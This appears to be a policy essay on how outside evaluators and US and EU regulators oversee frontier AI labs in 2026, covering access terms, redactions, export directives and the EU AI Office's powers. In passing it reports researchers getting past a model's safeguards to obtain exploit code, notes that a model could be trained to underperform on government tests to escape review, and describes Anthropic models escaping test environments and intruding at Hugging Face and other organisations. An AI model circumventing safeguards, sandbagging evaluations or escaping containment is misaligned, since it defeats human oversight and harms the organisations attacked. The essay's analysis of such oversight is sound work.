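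In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed really able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

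Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. Listing those questions is close to the "insufficient evidence" finding that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

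Apollo's publication rights are fairly close to METR's at Anthropic. The bigger difference is in how Apollo may use what people tell it. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI ignored a worrying test result. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken or out of date, but it also gives OpenAI a chance to keep a true statement out of print when no document proves it.

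If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee with bad news therefore couldn't discuss it with them without the company learning of the contact, which a nervous employee would want to avoid. METR had asked in its October proposal for private interviews with staff.

OpenAI's employees may have a particular reason to be nervous. The company dismissed three researchers, two of whom link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies this, and an outsider can't tell who is right without the company's personnel records. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who suspect that talking to an evaluator could get them fired will talk less. Curtis Haire's colleagues at the Idaho reactor station faced a similar uncertainty after he testified about censorship and lost his post.

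Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessors as credible and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but says the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. However, comparing all four only with METR at Anthropic would be unfair, because evaluators in Anthropic's lower tiers also have narrow tasks and, in SecureBio's case, need permission to publish.

### The November report on Anthropic

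METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, shows what outside evaluators can learn from deep access and how little of it may reach the public. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of better AI systems, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

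METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They received scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, and internal surveys and analyses, and they held about fifteen interviews with key employees. METR called the access unprecedented, although the agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic in a few cases withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

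METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish came mainly from an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was less precise, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

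METR also attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80 percent, again with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It saw no evidence of a serious obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months. However, its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more, and it did not put much trust in its final view.

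Two details suggest the access was worth having. First, Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people had given them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Second, Anthropic's published documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, a correction no outsider could have made from public information.

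METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so that readers know where the gaps are.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

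The safety argument is plausible. If a particular method has doubled the pace of research at one laboratory, describing it would probably help the others. But a company also has a commercial reason to hide the same passages, so a reader can't tell which reason explains any given redaction it sent to METR.

METR said that the report did not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team disagreed among themselves. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful. If the evidence had been clear, a trustworthy summary might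 have been almost as good as the original. As it is, other experts could reasonably read the evidence differently, but no other group can see it. In Gujarat, engineering colleges kept auditors honest by repeating their measurements, and nobody can yet do that with METR's reading of Anthropic's files.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests one way to get a second reading. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full report. A committee could keep the details confidential, but it would need staff who could understand them. Giving a second evaluator the same access might well be quicker.

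A published conclusion alone can be enough to hold a company to a commitment, provided that people trust whoever reached it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee describing her colleagues' work, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood under that policy.

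Anthropic's willingness to allow the conclusion to be published is harder to interpret. The conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast. A report that found a serious failure and offered no commercial advantage would better test whether the company tolerates bad news.

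The report is also an imperfect test of the October arrangement, because METR and Anthropic had agreed on it earlier and under different terms. The main agreements of 2026 differ most in what the company may remove and what the evaluator may then say about it:

| Assessment | What the company may keep out of the published report | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information in the summary | Could not independently disclose redactions |
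| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions about risk | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic, announced in October | Narrowly defined categories of information | The nature of the redactions, and whether METR thinks they were justified |
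| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Under the October terms, Anthropic could no longer remove a passage just because it was non-public. How much more METR could have published depends on how the two sides interpret the categories. An explanation of why research has become faster might mention the architecture of Anthropic's models in places, but 100 pages of evidence on computing power, staff and surveys would be hard to fit into that category. If a future report by the embedded team has gaps as large as this one's, either the categories are wider than Anthropic suggested or METR has chosen not to contest them.

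### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

METR's independence matters if the public has to trust its judgement. In his September post, which Townhall reproduced, David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He also objected to using the same evaluators to police weaker competitors.

METR's staff have ties to Anthropic and to other AI companies. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, under Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former employees of all three leading laboratories. METR also developed an early version of the idea that a company should strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable, and many developers have since based their safety policies on this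 idea. Because METR now assesses companies whose policies it helped to inspire, it may be slow to notice if the approach itself is wrong.

The charge about investors takes longer to check. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its assessments. It relies on donations, and in August it announced about $71 million of new commitments over six months. Its published supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

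These rules stop Anthropic from paying METR, but they include nothing about shareholders who don't work at the company, and Sacks's complaint was partly about investors. Two of the supporters on METR's list have ties to men who invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Schmidt Sciences is the charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

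Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made a more elaborate version of the charge, arguing that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the grant-makers Bass named, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's published list names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which combine money from many donors, so it doesn't rule out a connection.

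Sacks is therefore right that the ties exist, but their existence does not establish whether they bias METR's work or in which direction. A donor with Anthropic shares might want lenient reviews. Sacks and other critics also suspect that METR and Anthropic share an interest in regulation that would burden competitors. If so, METR would be more likely to exaggerate dangers than to hide them.

METR's record is fairly good evidence that it isn't lenient. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automated research, and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and framing of the questions. It also objected that people have difficulty estimating such things accurately, as its own earlier research had shown.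 And it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

The May review is much less informative about a shared outlook. A group that believes AI is dangerous would naturally press Anthropic to take the danger more seriously, and Anthropic's leaders largely share that belief. Funding rules and critical reviews cannot rule out this kind of cultural capture. Someone who doubted that AI is dangerous might have asked different questions. On deliberate capture, Infobae finds no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions or that the two have coordinated a strategy, and Sacks's post includes none.

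METR depends on frontier laboratories for access, and every one of them can refuse it. Having more than one possible provider may therefore reduce the concern less than a reader might expect.

METR also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, provided as tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. A company that disliked a review could withdraw this computing or METR's access. METR can test publicly available models without a developer's help, as it has done with DeepSeek's, but it could not have written the November report without such help.

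This pressure is better documented than any chain of donations because METR, to its credit, has described it. In an earlier statement, METR said that its need for good relations with AI companies had affected some of its judgements. The same pressure weakens the right to contest redactions. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction, and readers would see only that it had not objected. A law guaranteeing access would remove much of the pressure, because the company could no longer withdraw that access. Having another body choose the evaluator, as in the common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, would also remove much of it.

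### What METR knows and cannot publish

METR now keeps secrets too. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few people may see. At the most restricted level, researchers refer to an unreleased model only by a codename, and colleagues outside the project don't learn which developer is involved. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such precautions, since they fear that evaluators could share the companies' methods with competitors. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

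The same precautions give METR some informational power over everyone who relies on it. METR's president submitted written testimony to the Senate in September on incidents involving AI agents. If a senator asked him why METR believes Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, he could cite the published test scores but would have to leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative.

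## The US government's review of frontier models in 2026

A senator who wants the evidence METR has to leave out could ask the executive branch, which employs its own testers. In 2026 officials examined several frontier models before their public release. In June they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third, and they published almost none of the evidence behind either decision.

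### Voluntary testing and the order of 2 June

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, mainly for security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It cannot require developers to submit their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May to let CAISI test their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. CAISI also could not block a release, so a developer who disputed its findings had no decision to appeal.

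Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that its tests, even if rigorous, are not independent of the companies. CAISI does depend on the companies because, like METR, it needs their cooperation. The government partly chose this dependence. President Biden had set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' own attacks on their models, and Trump scrapped it on the fourth day of his second term, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

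Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June 2026. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a review with these features:

- A classified process would measure how good a model is at hacking and similar tasks.
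- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The government would help to select those partners.

The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. It also creates no rights that companies can enforce in court. The lack of enforceable rights is normal for an executive order and mostly harmless in a voluntary scheme. But officials share the classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a participating company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model may never see the test.

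### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, and only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems lost access too.

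The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips to China. With this letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department appeared to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item for the first time. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. It relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to control access by all foreigners.

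In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Just Security.

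In this case the government had the evidence, and Anthropic had to work out what it was supposed to fix, whereas regulators usually complain that the company has the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5. If so, the directive kept nothing from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the department published no analysis to compare with Anthropic's.

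Amazon stood to lose money from the directive because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers. It is therefore doubtful that regulatory capture was the motive for its part in taking Anthropic's product off the market, even though Amazon also develops AI models itself.

Anthropic had few ways to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its customer Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the directive went beyond the statute. The department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for a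 court to reverse.

By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 26 June that the company's efforts had "yielded significant progress", as Fortune (2026) reported, and let some American organisations use Mythos again. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. It presents these promises as an extension of existing cooperation, but the talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promises were also a condition of getting Fable back.

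### OpenAI's next model and the August process

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, but the government used no legal power against the company. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The only explanation came from an unnamed source, who said the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

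OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that Altman told employees that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Publicly, OpenAI said it had agreed to the limit at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

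OpenAI could legally have refused. But Anthropic's models were still offline for most users, and Lutnick, who had signed the directive against them, spoke to Altman that week to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. A request from an official who has just shut down a competitor's product is hard to refuse. A request also produces no formal decision for a court to review, so a company can contest it only by refusing. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the restrictions on both companies ended within weeks, through informal negotiations.

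Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies agreed to the framework, which the administration said it would not publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its main terms from sources and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but apparently defines neither condition clearly. Developers submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and various officials review them for up to 30 days. During the review, the developer may have to restrict its own employees' use of the model, which could reduce the danger from internal use.

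The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Some open-weight developers might welcome the exclusion, but others fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable AI rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." A company that knows the criteria can design its next model and its launch date around them, while its smaller rivals can't. That is an advantage even if nobody planned it, but calling it regulatory capture would also require evidence that the large companies had asked for the secrecy.

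| Step | Legal power used | What officials published | What the company could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | None | That the agreements existed | Nothing, but it could decline to take part |
| Order of 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | The order, but not the test for covered models | Nothing, since the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Directive to Anthropic | Export control law | No detailed reasons | Mainly whether the department had exceeded its powers |
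| Request to OpenAI | None | No official reasons | Nothing, but it could refuse |
| August process | None beyond the June order | That officials had finished it | No published right of appeal |

In September, six companies signed a White House accord that added checks inside the companies. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for these checks, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

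### The objection to presidential regulation

In *Presidential Regulation* (2025), the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman describe a way of governing the economy in which the president bypasses Congress and the federal agencies and imposes rules directly. The president's power to do this comes from the Constitution or from broad statutes on emergencies and national security. Courts review such actions less strictly than they review an agency's, and the president doesn't have to publish a draft and invite comments, as an agency normally must. Meyer and Sitaraman consider the results less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

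Meyer and Sitaraman wrote about presidential regulation before the events of 2026, and their example from AI was an order by Biden. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to the June interventions, but it doesn't fit perfectly. Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish presidential regulation from cases where a president tells an agency how to use its own powers, and the directive to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, acting under an export statute. Still, most of their complaints apply. The department invited no comments, and judges had little room to review what it did. The policy was also unstable. The president disclaimed any licensing of AI models on 2 June, his commerce secretary required a licence on 12 June, and the requirement was gone by the end of the month.

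One defence of presidential regulation is that voters elect the president but not agency staff. Meyer and Sitaraman reply, in a passage quoted in Jotwell, that a law requires compromise among representatives from the whole country and an agency has to hear the people its rule affects, while a president acting alone decides "which outside interest groups to consult". The August meeting, where a few large companies heard the terms and smaller ones did not, is close to the selective consultation they describe.

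Richard Murphy, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, suspects the main cause is that Congress has become less interested in legislating and less able to do it. If he is right, criticising presidents will achieve little until Congress legislates.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Security officials had good reasons to hurry. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee in June that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama quotes this in Persuasion and adds that experts later qualified the description. Even a weaker version would be alarming. An ordinary rule can also take many months to write, while a new model can have millions of users on its first day.

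Some secrecy is also reasonable. A detailed account of how Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards would have helped others do the same, and a developer who knows the NSA's test questions can train a model to do badly on them and escape review.

These are good arguments for acting before explaining, but they don't justify never explaining. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could say what kind of threat it was addressing, what a company had to do about it, and whether other models might have the same weakness. The department could have done that without revealing the technique, especially once Anthropic had blocked it.

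The case for secrecy was stronger in December. Officials urged a faster move away from some of the encryption now in use because AI had led to unpublished discoveries about it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). They also said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA reports that officials and the AI companies repeated this assessment at their meeting on 3 December. The two messages are compatible, since an attack might be too expensive to use widely today and still be a reason to start replacing systems, which takes years. But a hospital or a bank can't check either message, so it has to decide how much to spend, and how soon, by trusting people who have seen the evidence.

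Publishing a working attack on encryption that people still use could do enormous damage, so officials may be right to wait. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the problem, and two governments are less likely than one to invent or exaggerate it. Anthropic had published separate findings about newer encryption methods a few days earlier, and outside cryptographers could read them and judge that they did not break the American standards. Nobody outside a small group can check the undisclosed findings this way. Officials could at least promise to publish them by a certain date, or once the most important systems have switched to other encryption.

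### David Sacks's investments

When the public has to trust officials' judgement, it also has reason to care what they own. David Sacks ran AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House as a special government employee, a category that lets outside experts serve for up to 130 days a year and keep their private work. He stayed at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, while he held the role.

Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but whoever appointed an official can grant a waiver, only after finding the interest "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the official's service. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments.

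The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that David Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI (*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, 2025). Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

His defence has some force. He did sell a great deal, and the government would struggle to recruit people who understand AI companies if it accepted only those who had never invested in one. The number 449 is also a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, since many software companies now have some tie to AI. But the newspaper pointed out that his public filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales. Without that information, readers could not check the White House's judgment that his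 interests were small enough.

Sacks had left that post before June, and the interventions went against his stated views. Fukuyama interprets the interventions as a defeat for the faction that opposed regulation. Sacks's investments may have influenced earlier policy, but they did not prevent the government from restricting the industry's most valuable new products.

### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

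The president can fire the commerce secretary and the director of the NSA at will, so removal protection played no part in the 2026 reviews. It would matter more for any agency that Congress might create. Amodei, for example, wants a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

*Trump v. Slaughter* probably means that Congress can't protect the heads of such an agency from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The Court said executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases against private parties and suing them in federal court. Blocking a company's model would almost certainly count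 as executive power too.

The ruling bears on one of Sacks's fears, because a regulator that no elected official could dismiss might itself become the new threat. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the majority had unsettled more than a century of practice and had not explained why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, Michigan Public reports, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job while her case continues. The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

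Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the president's opponents. Both have drawbacks for AI oversight. If blocking a model takes a supermajority, a few members could let a dangerous one through. If the commission needs a minimum number of members to act, a president can disable it by dismissing some of them, as happened to the privacy board in 2025. Rules of procedure look more promising, because the Court has never questioned Congress's right to set them for agencies generally. A law could require the agency to give the developer written reasons within days and to publish a version of them later. The president could still replace the people who wrote the reasons, but it would be harder to hide the reasons themselves.

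### Courts, published criteria and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows that a court can make officials produce documents. In February and March Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures. The government then had to file the documents that justified them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record "slim". Fortune (2026) reports that a narrower case, about a different rule, is still pending in Washington.

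That order came about six months after the first measure. The export controls on Fable lasted eighteen days, so a full trial would have come far too late. A temporary injunction is quicker, but a judge will hesitate to grant one when officials say national security is at stake and the evidence is secret.

Published criteria would let a company tell in advance whether its model was likely to raise concerns. Officials could describe the abilities that concern them and keep the test questions classified. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could add a public entry to its list of controlled technologies, so that every developer would know the threshold. However, a developer could then aim for a result just under the threshold.

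On 30 June, the day the department lifted the controls, Anthropic proposed its own criteria for judging ways around a model's safeguards. The criteria are how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. These are sensible criteria, and Anthropic is drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But officials who adopted the result would be judging the companies by criteria the companies had designed. Anthropic's tests also imply that the June incident would score low on the first criterion.

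In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would give a civilian agency the power to suspend dangerous models. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, argued that AI governance belongs in such an agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Anthropic's leaked draft bill also included a power to block models, but critics doubted that anyone would ever use it because the threshold was so high. Fukuyama warns that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write detailed rules into any such bill. The agency would therefore need a good deal of discretion, and the more it has, the more valuable a duty to explain its decisions becomes.

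The Remote Access Security Act is narrower. It would let the Commerce Department control remote access to technology already subject to export rules. A future letter like the one to Anthropic would then have a stronger legal basis, even if the department gave no reasons for it.

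## The European AI Office and its legal power to demand information

American officials saw frontier models in 2026 mostly because developers agreed to share them. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand access and have a developer fined for refusing. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Office could only ask for cooperation until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

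### Documents, access and fines

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that developers must already keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic much less explanation than this when it ordered the company to restrict Fable 5.

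If the documents aren't enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to test the model itself to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access to the model and its source code. The Office could therefore check a developer's description of its model, whereas the FAA had to rely on Boeing's description of MCAS.

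Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market. Before the Commission gives such an order, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is probably quicker than litigation, but it involves the private, repeated dealings that Ayres and Braithwaite thought made capture easier.

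A developer that ignores a request, misleads the Office or obstructs a test risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. The Act that the EU passed in 2024 and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* both give 3 percent, but Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for refusing information or access.

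The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law, amended the Act in 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It didn't postpone the Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Office also has exclusive authority over many AI systems whose developer made the underlying model. Mondaq reports that when the Office investigates these systems, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people.

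### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies received questions about safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

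The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and similar intrusions by Anthropic's models at three other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. Under a voluntary scheme, it could not have required the companies to provide more.

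The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. For models, Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from other requests. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", so the companies probably had to reply.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as a test of that limit. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the lawyer Barry Scannell thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes during development. A Commission official replied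 that the Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

Under the official's reading, the Office could investigate an escape but would have little basis for checking a test environment before anything goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore contest some of the Office's questions. But both sell models in Europe, and the Office can certainly ask how they secure those.

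By mid-October, the requests had not led to any published finding, and in Mondaq's account, tests by the Office were still to come. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU aimed to have additional evaluation capacity running by 2027. Until then, the Office may have the legal power to test models more extensively than it can in practice.

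### Confidentiality and the scientific panel

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the law, to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. This makes the power to demand information easier to defend, because a developer can't object that its rivals will read the answers. It also means the public learns little from those answers. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used to train each model, but someone who wants to know whether Anthropic's test environments are now secure would have to trust the Office, much as readers of METR's November report have to trust METR.

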